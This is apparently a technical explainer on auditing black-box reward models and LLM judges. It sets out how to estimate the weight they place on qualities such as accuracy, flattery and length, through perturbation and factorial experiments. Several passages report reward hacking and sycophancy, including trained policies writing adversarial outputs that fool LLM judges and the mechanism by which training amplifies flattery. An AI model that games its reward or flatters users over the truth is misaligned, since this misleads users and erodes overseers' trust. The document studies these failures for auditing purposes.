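# Estimating how a black-box reward model weights different qualities of an output

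## Reward models and the weights hidden in their scores

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, R(x, y), that estimates how good the response is. Developers use these scores to train language models. The model being trained, called the policy, writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy to produce high-scoring responses more often.

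A reward model might give a score of 2.3 to a response that is accurate, long, polite and flattering, without showing how much each quality contributed. Researchers can estimate those contributions without seeing inside the model, by changing one quality of the response and recording how the score changes. The meaning of these estimates depends on how the score was produced.

### How a reward model learns to score

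People can usually say which of two answers they prefer, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good one. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used such preferences to train OpenAI's InstructGPT models, and their method became standard. They hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt from best to worst. Each ranking yields pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected. They used rankings on some 33,000 prompts to train a language model, with its last layer removed, to output a single number instead of text.

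The link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(R(x, y) − R(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns a gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training minimises −log σ(R(x, chosen) − R(x, rejected)), averaged over all pairs, which pushes the score of the chosen response above that of the rejected one. The gap is then the log odds that a labeller prefers the first response to the second.

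Only the differences between a reward model's scores on the same prompt are meaningful. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that shifting every score by an amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the policy that does best under the usual training objective. A score of 2.3 on one prompt therefore cannot be compared with a score of 1.1 on another.

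The training loss contains no term for accuracy, length or tone, so the reward model picks up whatever separated chosen from rejected responses in the data. If labellers tended to choose longer answers because those answers held more of the facts they needed, a model that rewards length for its own sake will fit the choices almost as well as one that rewards the facts. The labels also constrain the model only loosely. Ouyang and colleagues report that their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had learned from with about 72% accuracy. Models that weight the qualities quite differently could probably reach the same accuracy.

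Suppose a shopper asks whether a 20% discount followed by another 20% discount comes to 40% off. One answer, "No, 36%," is accurate but curt. Another flatters the shopper's maths and confirms that the total is about 40%, which is slightly wrong. If a reward model scores the flattering answer 0.4 higher, then by the Bradley-Terry formula it predicts that labellers would pick that answer about 60% of the time, which looks like a mild preference.

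### From scores to behaviour

Training can turn a mild preference into a strong habit. A policy that chased the score without restraint would wander into text unlike anything the reward model had learned from, where the scores are unreliable. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drift from a reference model, normally the policy's own starting point. The policy maximises the average of R(x, y) minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far its distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's. The constant β sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues, following earlier work, give the exact optimum:

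policy(y | x) = reference(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. It cancels in the ratio of two responses' probabilities, so training multiplies the odds between them by exp(gap / β). With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.4 multiplies the odds by e^4, or about 55. If the starting model gave the curt, correct answer ten times as often as the flattering one, the optimal policy would give the flattering one more than five times as often as the correct one.

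A real training run only approaches this optimum, and current pipelines have further stages after it, so the formula is a better guide to the direction a policy will move than to the distance. Still, the exponential explains why an auditor should care about weights that look small on the reward model's scale.

### Language models as judges

LLM judges are now an alternative to classic reward models. They are language models that receive written instructions and then score a response or choose the better of two. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces a well-known judging prompt, which instructs the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and not to let length influence the verdict. Such a prompt lists qualities but doesn't specify their weights, such as how many points of depth offset one error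 of fact, and an instruction to disregard length isn't evidence that the judge does so.

Developers use judges as training signals in practice. For tasks whose results are hard to verify, the Chinese company DeepSeek replaced scalar reward models with a "generative reward model" in training its V4 series. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the policy network itself serves as this reward model and assesses responses with the help of rubrics (written lists of criteria). *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3 as well. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-play include expressiveness, creativity and consistency over long dialogues. The survey adds that developers often document these practices only in part, so an outsider may not even know the criteria, let alone their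 weights.

A more capable judge does not remove the problem either. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used a large judge's preferences to train smaller judges, then used those to train policies. Policies trained with judges that reasoned step by step earned high marks from the large judge, but they did so by writing adversarial outputs that also fooled other LLM judges. The judges gave weight to something in those outputs that nobody had intended them to reward. From here on, "reward model" includes any judge whose verdicts steer training, since it does the same job.

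### Quality dimensions and effective weights

Describing a reward model's weights requires a list of the qualities being weighted. A quality dimension, q_i, is one property of an output that can vary. For example, annotators for *HelpSteer* (2023), a dataset from NVIDIA, rated responses from one to five on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Someone has to choose any such list, and its items tend to overlap. HelpSteer's guidelines count freedom from repetition as part of coherence, so padding a response with repeated points both raises its verbosity and lowers its coherence.

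The effective weight r_i of dimension i is the slope ∂R/∂q_i, the change in reward per unit increase in q_i when every other dimension stays fixed. If the reward were a weighted sum, R = r_1 q_1 + r_2 q_2 + …, each weight would be a constant. In a real reward model, the weights may vary with the prompt and the response. For example, a first compliment may raise the score while a fifth lowers it, and warmth may count for more in a reply to a worried patient than in a reply to a request for code. An effective weight is therefore local, and any single figure for it is an average over some set of prompts and responses.

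The discount question shows why one score, or even two, is not enough to determine these slopes. If the curt answer rates 5 for accuracy and 1 for flattery, and the flattering one rates 3 and 5, then moving from the first to the second loses two points of accuracy and gains four of flattery. If nothing else counts, the gap of 0.4 requires that 4 × r_flattery − 2 × r_accuracy = 0.4. This is one equation with two unknowns, so different pairs of slopes can satisfy it. The table gives three invented reward models that do. Its last two rows concern a further answer, which contains the same compliment but puts the total at 60% off, and which rates 1 for accuracy.

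| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on accuracy | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Weight on flattery | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Score gap, flattering answer minus curt answer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Score gap, badly wrong flattering answer minus curt answer | 0 | −1.6 | 0.4 |
| Predicted chance that labellers prefer the badly wrong answer | 50% | 17% | 60% |

Nobody could tell the three models apart on the original pair, but they give very different training signals. Model B gives low scores to serious errors whatever the tone, while Model C's scores don't depend on truth. Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that a single score gives the policy only one dimension of feedback, however elaborate the model behind it. The policy can climb only in the direction in which the score rises fastest, and the effective weights are that direction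 in the space of qualities.

One perturbation, meaning a deliberate change to a prompt or response, is enough to distinguish the three models. Correcting the figure in the flattering answer from 40% to 36%, while keeping the compliment, raises accuracy by two points. The score rises by 0.4 under Model A, by 2.0 under Model B and not at all under Model C. Dividing each increase by two gives that model's weight on accuracy. The original and corrected answers form a counterfactual pair, two responses to one prompt that ideally differ in a single dimension. This pair falls short of that ideal because the corrected answer has to tell the shopper that the guess was wrong, which makes it less flattering.

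### Three sets of weights

Effective weights are easy to mistake for two other quantities. The principal's weight, w_i, is how much the people whom the system should serve value one more unit of dimension i. The behavioural weight is the one that a trained policy acts as if it placed on dimension i. Wang and Huang model it as a mixture:

behavioural weight on i = λ r_i + (1 − λ) w_i

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the policy is driven by the evaluation signal rather than by the principal's aims that it has adopted as its own. For a quality that the evaluation misses entirely, only the second term remains. Wang and Huang call this mixture the "effective weight" when they set out their model but later use the same term for r_i, which can confuse readers.

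Someone who takes r_i for w_i will read a high weight on length as proof that users like long answers. The reward can diverge from the purpose even when the designers know that it does. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because the team cared more about those two. The reward model was trained on the first set of priorities. The reward can also diverge without the designers noticing. In an example from Wang and Huang, raters struggle to tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from an incorrect but pleasing one, so a reward model trained on their choices gives satisfaction more weight, relative to accuracy, than the principal does.

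Inferring r_i from a policy's behaviour is a different mistake. Suppose the reward model puts a weight of 0.6 on flattery, people put 0.1 on it, and λ is 0.3. The behavioural weight is then 0.25, so an auditor who watched only the policy would underestimate the reward model's weight on flattery by more than half. The policy's behaviour also depends on the reference model from which training started. In the formula for the trained policy, the reward adjusts the reference model's probabilities, so a policy may flatter because the reference model did. Wang and Huang's mixture has no term for this; their equation has the principal's weights where the optimum that Rafailov and colleagues derive has the reference model. The two accounts agree only to the extent that the reference model already behaves as people would want, which is a large assumption.

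### From the idea to a method

Wang and Huang want the weights to compute a "distortion index", the ratio of the behavioural weight to the principal's weight, before a system goes into use. They justify this largely by noting that reward models, unlike most human performance reviews, have a known and often differentiable structure, so software can compute slopes directly. But outsiders seldom have access to that structure, and many judges are commercial models that anyone can query but few can inspect. For these, Wang and Huang propose "perturbation experiments for black-box models" in one line of an assessment procedure, but they don't say who should write the edits, how many an estimate needs, or what to do when an edit alters more than its target. A later software library, *reward-lens* (2026), doesn't provide a method either, since it computes its version of the index from labels on evaluation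 items rather than from perturbations.

The methods come from other work, much of it unconnected to the economics of distortion. In *RATE*, for instance, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) note that it is often unclear what a reward model rewards. They define its sensitivity to an attribute as the average change in reward when that attribute changes and all else stays fixed. For a quality that is either present or absent, this sensitivity is an effective weight. They estimate it using rewrites by a language model.

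Auditors want to know, for each quality that matters, whether it raises or lowers the reward model's score, by how much compared with the other qualities, and with what margin of error. They also need these estimates in a form they can compare with what people value, so that they can identify, before training, the qualities it is likely to inflate or neglect.

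## What scores, comparisons and finished systems can each reveal

If two reward functions would produce the same observations, an auditor cannot tell them apart by collecting more observations of the same kind. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes such reward functions as partially identifiable and identifies, for several kinds of data, which changes to the reward would leave the data unchanged. For an auditor estimating effective weights, this ambiguity matters only when reward functions that fit the data equally well have different weights.

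Auditors differ in what they can observe. A developer can read the reward model's scores and usually has copies of the policy from each stage of training. Anyone can download an open reward model and score text with it. Commercial judges typically return only a verdict or a rating. The reward models behind most commercial assistants are private, so outsiders can see only the text that the finished policy writes.

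### Numerical scores

An auditor who can see scores can estimate the effective weight of a quality by changing that quality in a response, scoring the new version and subtracting one score from the other. The main ambiguity in the scores is an arbitrary amount c(x) that can be added to every score on a prompt. Both versions answer the same prompt, so c(x) cancels and doesn't affect the effective weight.

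The term c(x) doesn't cancel between prompts. Suppose a reward model scores answers to legal questions 2 points lower than recipes, and the legal answers run 400 words longer. An auditor who pooled the two would find a weight of −0.005 per word, even if the reward model gave length no weight. Developers meet the same problem when they combine several reward models. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) notes that the median or minimum of several models' scores is meaningless if each model has a different c(x), and adds a small penalty in training that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Another remedy would be to collect comparisons between responses to different prompts, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical reason to exclude.

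Ordinary preference training leaves c(x) free, but the values that models end up with can still carry information. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used reward models to pick the best 30% of a pool of responses to many prompts. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. This didn't change any ranking within a prompt, but with all six of their main reward models, the responses selected the second time were less helpful, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0-to-4 scale. A developer who filters training data this way therefore relies on information in the scores that effective weights don't describe. c(x) makes no difference to a policy trained on the scores in the usual way.

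The size of the scores also needs careful interpretation. Doubling both the scores and β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so a weight of 0.4 can only be called large or small relative to β. A judge's instructions also limit its ratings to a fixed range. A response that already has the top rating cannot gain from any improvement, so every weight measured there is zero or negative. The way a score is calculated also depends on access to the judge. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski could compute the expected rating from the model's probabilities for open judges, but averaged ten sampled ratings for two closed ones, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5.

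### Choices between two responses

A judge that only picks a winner hides the scale of its weights. Suppose it picks y over y′ with probability

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(α(R(x, y) − R(x, y′)))

where α measures how consistently its choices follow the reward. One judge might have weights of 1.0 on accuracy and 0.6 on flattery, with α at 1. Another might have weights of 2.0 and 1.2, with α at 0.5. The two judges choose with identical probabilities on every pair, because only the products of α and the weights affect the choices. An auditor can't recover either set of weights, but flattery counts for 0.6 times as much as accuracy in both, and unlimited comparisons would reveal that ratio.

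In the models economists use to study consumer choice, each coefficient gives a variable's effect relative to the standard deviation of whatever the model leaves out (SAS, *The BCHOICE Procedure*). Hess and Train (2017) add that people who are little affected by the omitted factors have larger coefficients on all the included ones, and that choice data can't separate this difference in scale from other differences in the coefficients. If all of one judge's estimated weights are twice another's, the first judge may simply be more consistent. Differences in the ratios between weights are better evidence that two judges value different things.

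Noise in a judge's choices helps reveal how large its reward differences are. A judge that always picks the flattering answer over the curt one could have a gap of 0.04 between them or 4. If it picks the flattering answer 60% of the time, the gap must be 0.4 (taking α as 1). Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, with unlimited data, noisy choices of this form reveal the sizes of differences in reward, whereas noiseless choices reveal at most an ordering. Their result fixes the scale, unlike the example of the two judges, because they treat the amount of noise as known. An auditor who sets a judge's sampling temperature to zero, so that it always returns its most probable verdict, loses this information.

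Even then, it can be possible to recover the ratio between two weights. Applying any increasing function h to R leaves the ordering of responses unchanged. It multiplies each weight r_i by h′(R), which is the same for every quality at a given response, so the ratio r_i/r_j does not change. To find this ratio from verdicts alone, the auditor has to look for the amount of one quality that exactly makes up for a loss of another, as trade-off experiments do. Length can vary finely enough for this. If a quality is either present or absent, the auditor may learn only that one change matters more than another.

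A judge's noise need not follow the sigmoid curve, and Skalse and colleagues warn that their result relies heavily on the form of the noise. Using small edits partly reduces this dependence. If the probability of a choice is any smooth increasing function F of the difference in reward, with F(0) = 1/2, then a small improvement of Δq_i raises the chance of winning by about F′(0) × r_i × Δq_i. The unknown slope F′(0) is the same for every quality, so it cancels in the ratios between the r_i values.

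### Which unit to use

A ratio of weights still depends on the units the auditor uses for each quality. Suppose a hypothetical reward model adds 0.002 to the score for each extra word and 1.0 for each factual error avoided, so the weight per error is 500 times the weight per word. If the policy's responses to a typical prompt have a standard deviation of 150 words in length and 0.2 in number of errors, a one-standard-deviation change in length shifts the score by 0.3, while a one-standard-deviation change in errors shifts it by only 0.2.

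| Unit of length | Weight on length | Weight on accuracy | Length ÷ accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 0.002 | 1.0 per error avoided | 0.002 |
| 100 words | 0.2 | 1.0 per error avoided | 0.2 |
| One standard deviation of the policy's outputs | 0.3 | 0.2 per standard deviation of errors | 1.5 |

Length looks negligible in the first row and more important than accuracy in the last, although the reward model is the same throughout.

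The last row is the best guide to what training will change first. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that, under weak optimisation against a learned reward with the usual penalty for drift, the average of any property of the responses shifts by roughly its covariance with the reward among the starting policy's responses, divided by β. (The paper uses β for the inverse of the β used here.) If the reward is a weighted sum and the qualities vary independently, that covariance is r_i times the variance of q_i. With β at 1, the invented policy's responses would grow longer by 0.002 × 150², or 45 words, and contain 0.04 fewer errors each. Those shifts are 0.3 and 0.2 standard deviations, as in the table. A reward can only favour differences that occur among the policy's responses, and this policy's responses vary considerably in length but rarely contain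 errors.

Standard deviations are a poor unit for a permanent record, however, because they depend on the policy and the set of prompts, and they change during training. If a policy always wrote 200 words, the weight on length would appear to be zero. People also can't easily judge in standard deviations, but they can say how many extra words they would read to avoid one error. An audit should therefore record weights in natural units, such as per 100 words or per factual error, and also report the standard deviations for the policy about to be trained. If only the ratios between weights are known, the audit can express each weight relative to that of one chosen quality. In this example, 100 words are worth a fifth of an error.

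### Only the trained policy

An auditor who cannot query the reward model at all may still learn something from the policy that it helped to train. By taking logarithms of the formula for the optimal policy and rearranging, Rafailov and colleagues obtain the reward:

R(x, y) = β log [policy(y | x) / reference(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it vanishes from the difference between two responses:

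R(x, y) − R(x, y′) = β × (log [policy(y | x) / reference(y | x)] − log [policy(y′ | x) / reference(y′ | x)])

In the discount example, suppose the reference model gives the curt, correct answer with probability 0.010 and the flattering one with probability 0.001, while the trained policy gives them with probabilities 0.002 and 0.011. The log ratio is 2.4 for the flattering answer and −1.6 for the curt one, a difference of 4.0. With β at 0.1, the reward gap is 0.4. The auditor could then edit the flattering answer, recompute the probabilities and estimate effective weights without seeing a score.

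For this calculation, the auditor needs the probability that each model assigns to every token (a word or part of a word) of a response that the auditor has chosen, and many commercial services don't provide it. The auditor also needs access to the reference model. Without β, the auditor can recover only the ratios of the weights. The policy must also be close to its optimum, which Shapira and colleagues say holds for the usual training algorithms only when they run near convergence on a sufficiently expressive model. The penalty for drift is essential, for much the same reason that noise helps with comparisons. A policy trained without it would put all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, so the auditor could identify those responses but learn little about the gaps between the rest.

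Even with all of this in hand, the result may not describe any one reward model. Suppose training has several stages, each with its own reward R_k and constant β_k, and each taking the previous stage's policy as its reference. If every stage reaches its optimum, the log ratios add up:

log [final policy(y | x) / first model(y | x)] = R_1(x, y)/β_1 + R_2(x, y)/β_2 + … + a term that depends only on x

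If flattery has a weight of 0.1 in the first stage, with β at 0.1, and of 0.3 in the second, with β at 0.5, its combined weight is 0.1/0.1 + 0.3/0.5 = 1.6. The auditor can't tell how much of the 1.6 came from each stage without the intermediate policy, which developers seldom publish. Stages that use no reward model also contribute. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example responses, is a way of inferring the reward behind those examples under standard assumptions, and that a reward can be recovered from the resulting model. If the examples were flattering, flattery would have a positive weight even if its weight in every later reward model were zero.

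### Attempts to reconstruct rewards from behaviour

Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, and several groups have tried it on language models. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) do this without token probabilities. For each prompt, they mix one response from the trained policy with four from the model it started from, and train a network to identify the trained policy's response. The best possible network scores each response by the log ratio above, plus an amount that depends only on the prompt. They tested the method on policies they had trained themselves from Llama-2-7B, using five known reward models. The reconstructed reward ordered pairs of responses the same way as the true one 84% to 88% of the time. New policies trained on the reconstructions won 46% to 49% of comparisons against the original policies, with GPT-4 as the judge.

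Those are good results under favourable conditions, with a known starting model and training that the researchers controlled. They don't establish that the weights are right. A reconstruction could agree with the true reward on 85% of pairs and go wrong mainly where one output is more accurate and the other more flattering, which are the pairs an auditor cares about. Beigi and colleagues do identify nameable qualities from the reconstruction, by splitting the network's internal activity into features. For a policy with a known bias towards length, they found 22 suspect features in four groups: verbose elaboration, redundant restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. The method needs perhaps 100 to 500 examples of the misbehaviour to begin with, so the auditor has to know roughly what to look for.

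An earlier experiment shows that different reward functions can fit the same behaviour about equally well. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text. They then looked for reward functions that scored the trained models' non-toxic outputs above toxic ones from before training. The rewards they recovered classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% and 89% accuracy. They also compared 60 versions of the reward, saved at successive points in one run on the smaller model. Eight did about equally well but scored the sentences differently, some mainly penalising toxicity and others mainly rewarding its absence. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as a strength, since a developer can pick the version that suits the task, but it also gives anyone trying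 to measure the reward a policy was trained on a reason not to trust any single reconstruction.

One response is to estimate a distribution of possible rewards. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) does this with Bayesian statistics, starting from a broad spread of possible weights and narrowing it over five rounds of data. A policy trained on the average reward after round one learned to avoid toxic words by repeating itself, losing the topic or breaking off abruptly. Policies trained on the rewards from later rounds avoided those failures and reduced toxicity about as much as a policy trained on the true reward. On helpfulness, a vaguer quality than toxicity, the inferred reward ranked the right response higher in only about 73% of pairs, and using a model with eight billion parameters instead of one billion hardly helped.

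Bou and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features taken from a language model. If those features miss a quality that the true reward depends on, more data will narrow the distribution without correcting it. It is better to send edited responses to the reward model itself when possible, and to reconstruct the reward only when just the policy is available.

### When no single weight exists

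Even with perfect access to scores, an auditor may find that a quality has no single weight. A compliment might add 0.5 to the score of a correct answer and 0.1 to the score of a wrong one. The auditor would then correctly calculate an average weight of 0.46 if 90% of the responses in the audit are correct, and 0.30 for the same reward model if half are. The average can also drift as the policy is trained, because training changes the responses it produces.

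Weights also vary by prompt, sometimes by design. ArmoRM, an open reward model, uses the prompt to decide how to combine its scores for separate qualities. This variation can be desirable, since people also want different things from a condolence letter and a tax calculation. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) warns that ordinary Bradley-Terry training may instead raise the weight on a quality everywhere, including on prompts where it is irrelevant, if most of the preferred responses in the data have that quality, such as detail or politeness. An average over all prompts would miss this fault, so an auditor needs to estimate the weight separately for prompts where the quality should count and prompts where it should not.

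A judge that compares responses in pairs may have no underlying reward function whose weights an auditor could estimate. For example, it might pick a short answer over a medium one 70% of the time, the medium one over a long one 70% of the time, and the long one over the short one 70% of the time. No three scores can reproduce those choices. An auditor can still fit the Bradley-Terry model to them, but *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that whenever preferences don't fit that model exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on which responses went into the comparisons. In this example, length gets a positive weight if the policy seldom writes medium answers, because most comparisons are then between short and long, and a negative weight if it seldom writes long ones.

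An estimate should therefore specify the prompts and starting responses it covers, and include the spread of the slopes as well as their average. An average weight of 0.3 on flattery could come from a reward model that adds 0.3 for a compliment on every prompt, or from one that adds 1.5 when users ask for feedback on their own work, a fifth of the prompts, and nothing otherwise. A policy trained on the second model would flatter people about their own work, where an honest opinion is most useful to them.

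## Designing the perturbation experiment

The weights a perturbation experiment yields depend on its prompts, starting responses and edits, so these choices matter as much as the arithmetic.

### Preparing the responses

The first step is to list the dimensions to vary. An editor should be able to change each one without changing the others, which is hard with broad virtues. A blog post, *Constitutional sensitivities of LLM reward models*, measures how two open reward models respond when a language model revises responses to follow principles that about 1,000 Americans helped to draft. Both reward models were most sensitive to "The AI should have good qualities" and "The AI should tell the truth". Telling the truth is a good quality, so the two sensitivities may largely measure the same thing. "Number of false statements" would give the editor a definite target and let the auditor divide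 the change in reward by the number of false statements added or removed.

The experiment should use prompts like those the policy will receive and starting responses like those it will produce. When the reward isn't a simple weighted sum, Wang and Huang evaluate each slope at the point where the policy settles after training. The policy's final responses aren't available before training, so an auditor can start with its current responses and add the highest-scoring of many samples for each prompt, since training pushes the policy toward high-scoring responses. The blog post instead started from 200 responses labelled as rejected in a preference dataset, because the model that revised them could improve bad responses but would not make good ones worse. That makes the edits easier to write, but it measures the weights on responses that a well-trained policy seldom produces.

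The size of each change matters because a reward can rise steeply and then level off. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash rate freelancers' suitability for projects on a 10-point scale. For projects that required five years of experience, a freelancer with one year scored 2.25 points lower than one with five, while a freelancer with nine years gained only 0.07. The slope is about 0.56 points per year below the requirement and 0.02 above it, but comparing one year directly with nine would give 0.29 for the whole range. Daily rates above and below the client's target both lost points, so comparing a high rate with a low one could suggest that price hardly mattered. Any quality that a response can have too much of, such as length or caution, therefore needs at least three levels. Very small changes may not affect the score if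 the judge gives whole-number ratings.

Everything except the quality being tested should stay fixed, and length is the property that most often changes by accident. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, found that the longer of two summaries won 74% of decided comparisons. After they held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the figure fell to 57%. The benchmark in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) uses a looser control, excluding pairs with a length ratio above 2 when it tests for other biases. That limit still allows a response to grow from 200 words to 400. If a reward model adds 0.002 per word, the extra length adds 0.4 to the score, enough to hide a modest weight on tone. Language models usually write the edits, and their unintended changes need separate corrections.

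The auditor should score responses with the same model, instructions and response format used in the training run. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), pairs of judges that differed only in the underlying model disagreed on 36.5% of ambiguous items. The response format also matters. When Hoffmann and colleagues had Gemini rank freelancers instead of scoring them one by one, it relied more on skills and on socio-demographic characteristics. They also scored every freelancer-project pair three times, and the scores varied for only 2.48% of the pairs. When scores vary this little, an auditor learns more from adding new starting responses than from scoring the same ones again.

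### Turning score differences into weights

The simplest estimate is a finite difference, which divides the change in score by the change in the quality and averages over n starting responses:

estimated r_i = (1/n) × Σ_k [R(x_k, y_k′) − R(x_k, y_k)] / Δq_ik

Here y_k is the k-th starting response, y_k′ is the version with dimension i changed, and Δq_ik is the size of that change. If adding one compliment to each of three responses raises their scores by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3, the estimated weight is 0.3 per compliment.

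When edits change several dimensions at once, a regression can divide the credit:

R(x_k, y_k′) − R(x_k, y_k) = b + r_1 Δq_1k + r_2 Δq_2k + … + error

Least squares finds the weights that best reproduce the score differences. The constant b captures any score change that all edits share, regardless of their target. In the blog post, revision generally raised the scores. Its author attributes this partly to the revising model's polished writing, so each raw average includes some reward for polish. To separate b from the weights, the auditor needs edits that raise the qualities and also either edits that lower them or rewrites that leave them all unchanged.

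For a judge that only picks winners, the same sum goes inside the sigmoid:

P(y_k′ preferred to y_k) = σ(b + β_1 Δq_1k + β_2 Δq_2k + …)

Each β_i is α × r_i, so, as with any bare verdicts, only the ratios between the coefficients are informative.

### One change at a time, or every combination

Suppose that a response is either accurate or inaccurate, flattering or plain, and long or short. A hypothetical reward model adds 2.0 for accuracy, 0.8 for flattery and 0.3 for length, but subtracts 0.6 from a response that is both accurate and flattering. With A, F and L equal to 1 when the quality is present and 0 otherwise,

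R = 2.0 A + 0.8 F + 0.3 L − 0.6 A F

A full factorial design scores every combination:

| Accurate | Flattering | Long | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

Adding flattery to an inaccurate response raises the score by 0.8, from 0.0 to 0.8 if the response is short. Adding it to an accurate one raises the score by 0.2, from 2.0 to 2.2. Across the whole experiment, flattering responses average 1.65 and plain ones 1.15, so the average weight on flattery is 0.5. The difference between the two effects, 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, is an interaction, the amount by which the effect of one quality changes when another is present.

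An auditor who always started from a short, plain, inaccurate response and changed one quality at a time would find weights of 2.0, 0.8 and 0.3. These weights are correct for that starting point, but they add up to 3.1 for a response with all three qualities, which actually scores 2.5. The auditor would not see this discrepancy, because the experiment never scores a response with more than one quality changed.

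For the same number of scores, the factorial design also estimates main effects more precisely than changing one quality at a time. Suppose each score has independent noise of variance s², and the auditor spreads N scores evenly over the eight cells. Half the scores come from flattering responses and half from plain ones. The average of each half has variance s²/(N/2), so the difference between the averages has variance 4s²/N. If the auditor instead splits the scores evenly between a baseline and three single changes, each average rests on N/4 scores and the difference has variance 8s²/N. Changing one quality at a time thus takes twice as many scores to reach the same precision. With seven qualities it takes four times as many, because the baseline and seven single changes must share the scores, while every score in the factorial design contributes to every main effect. The interaction is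 harder to measure than the main effects. Its estimate has variance 16s²/N because it is a difference between two differences, and each of the four averages involved rests on only N/4 scores.

This advantage can disappear when the weights vary greatly between responses, because writing all eight versions of each starting response instead of four halves the number of starting responses an auditor can cover.

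Hoffmann and colleagues ran a full factorial design that paired each of 10,800 freelancer profiles with each of 16 project descriptions, for a total of 172,800 pairs. A weighted sum of the profiles' attributes explained 90% of the variation in Gemini's scores, and a more flexible model explained 93%, so interactions between attributes played a small part overall, though they still affected some groups. Arabic-sounding names had almost no average effect, but for freelancers with those names, the penalty for having no track record on the platform was slightly larger and the penalty for inexperience was slightly smaller.

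Crossing can also separate the effects of qualities that normally occur together. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) varied the author label shown to the judge independently of the text's real source. In an analysis that left out two judges, the label shifted the average rating by 0.47 points. Neither the effect of the real source (0.08) nor the interaction (−0.02) was distinguishable from zero.

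### Testing only some of the combinations

Testing every combination of ten qualities with two levels each would require 1,024 versions of every starting response. A fractional factorial design uses a chosen subset of these versions, but it can't separate some effects from others.

In the example above, an auditor could score only the four cells with an odd number of qualities present, which have mean scores of 2.0, 0.8, 0.3 and 2.5. The estimates for accuracy and flattery are 1.7 and 0.5, as in the full design. But the long responses average (0.3 + 2.5)/2 = 1.4 and the short ones (2.0 + 0.8)/2 = 1.4, so length seems to have no weight. The other four cells give it a weight of 0.6, and the true figure is halfway between, at 0.3. In the first subset, the long responses are the ones where accuracy and flattery are both present or both absent, so the estimate for length also includes the interaction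 between the other two, a problem statisticians call aliasing.

Larger designs can alias the effects of interest only with interactions that probably don't matter. *A randomised fractional factorial screening experiment to predict effective features*, a study of audit and feedback, tested six modifications to an audit report using 32 of the 64 possible combinations. Each main effect was aliased only with an interaction among the five other modifications, and each two-way interaction only with a four-way one. The analysis assumed that interactions among four or more modifications were negligible. The equivalent assumption seems reasonable for a reward model, but an auditor should expect accuracy and flattery to interact, so the design ought to keep that interaction separate from every main effect.

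### Lessons from conjoint analysis

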